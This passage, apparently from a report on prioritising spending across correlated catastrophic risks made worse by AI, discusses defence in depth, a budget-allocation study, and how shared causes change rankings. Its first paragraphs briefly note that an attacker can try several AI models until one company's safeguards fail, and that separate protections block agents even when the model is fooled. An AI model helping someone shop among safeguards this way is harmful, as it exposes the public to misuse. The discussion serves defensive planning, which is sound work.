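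For AI, diversity could mean checking a model's output with a second system that another team built from different data, so that the two are less likely to share a blind spot. Separation could mean storing the weights of different models under different credentials, or keeping missile-warning software off networks that other military systems use. Chan and colleagues recommend separate protections for AI agents that can operate laboratory equipment or biological software, in addition to those on the underlying model. These protections can then block an agent from ordering materials or running a machine even if someone has fooled the model.

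Buying from different companies doesn't guarantee diversity, because their products may contain the same software library, as different pumps at Sequoyah had the same packing. Diversity also helps only if an attacker has to get past every barrier. An attacker who needs only one AI model can try three companies with different safeguards. If each company's safeguards would fail against that attacker 10% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one will fail is 27%, compared with 10% if there were only one model to try.

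### Dividing a budget

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget between several independent risks when the goal is to survive all of them. Each risk has a current chance of survival, s, and an addressability, a, which is how much each unit of money raises that chance. If v is the amount spent on a risk, then:

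P(survive everything) = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

The best allocation depends on the ratio s ÷ a for each risk, which Elga and colleagues call "complacency". A risk deserves more money if it is cheap to reduce or if survival is currently unlikely. In their example, the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%. Raising the first by 5 points, to 9%, gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% × 40%), while raising the second by 40 points, to 80%, gives only 3.2% (4% × 80%).

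American volunteers then divided an imaginary $100 million between three risks. Across two experiments, 2,072 people passed the attention check. They sensibly gave more to risks that money could reduce, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival. Describing the risks in terms of survival made little difference, and neither did showing people how many times higher the chance of surviving each risk would be if that risk received the whole budget. Of the people shown these multiples, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

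The participants were members of the public, so officials might do better. They were also told that every dollar had the same effect. In practice, the first dollars spent on a risk often achieve the most, which is a good reason to spread money more evenly than is optimal in this model.

Differences in survival chances matter much less when all the risks are small. In a discussion on the EA Forum, Elga agreed that the effect is modest when survival chances are above 90%. If the chances are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement to the second. In the running example, the chances of avoiding each catastrophe for a year are between 97% and 99.25%, and a given reduction in cyber risk is worth only about 2% more than the same reduction in nuclear risk. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on where the money removes the most risk. If the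 whole budget would remove 0.6 percentage points of cyber risk, 0.4 of biological risk or 0.3 of nuclear risk, then under the formula all of it should go to cyber.

Multiplying the three survival chances gives the chance of surviving everything only if the risks are independent. If they share an AI condition as a cause, the analyst has to use the conditional formula instead, although this hardly changes the result in the running example. A bigger problem is that the formula for independent risks cannot represent an upstream measure. It assumes that each dollar raises the chance of surviving one risk, but a dollar spent on weight security changes the chance of the severe condition and so affects all three. In the conditional formula, lowering the chance of the severe condition by one percentage point raises the chance of a year without catastrophe by about 0.056 percentage points. An analyst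 can compare that gain with what the same money would achieve in a single domain.

Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on overall risk, so that nobody has to compare individual projects. This would also work for shared causes, and it would avoid counting overlapping benefits twice. The NRC's advisers had proposed something similar for reactors 25 years earlier.

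### When correlation changes the ranking

Upstream measures are attractive in the running example because AI raises all three risks (the level effect), and correlation adds almost nothing to their appeal. If the severe condition arose separately in each domain, with a 50% chance each time, the catastrophes would be independent, but a measure that halved all three chances would still save 1.43 points. The measures in the table also rank in the same order whether the goal is to lower the expected number of catastrophes or to avoid two in one year.

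The ranking can change if a single shock could cause all three catastrophes, as in the earlier example of a lethal shock with a 0.075% chance each year. Mitigation could aim to prevent that shock or to halve the biological risk from all other causes.

| Result | Prevent the shock | Halve the other biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the sum of the three risks | 0.23 points | 0.41 points |
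| Reduction in the chance of all three | 99.8% | 0.1% |

If the biological measure and preventing the shock cost the same, the biological measure is better at reducing the number of catastrophes, but preventing the shock is far better at keeping all three from happening together. Which one reduces total harm more depends on how much worse the combination would be than three separate catastrophes. If each catastrophe alone does one unit of harm, preventing the shock is better if the combination does more than about 5.5 units, which is 2.5 more than three separate catastrophes would do.

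The answer also depends on the probability of the shock, which is much harder to estimate than the size of the biological risk. If all three catastrophes together did ten extra units of harm, preventing the shock would be the better choice if its probability were above about one in 3,000 a year.
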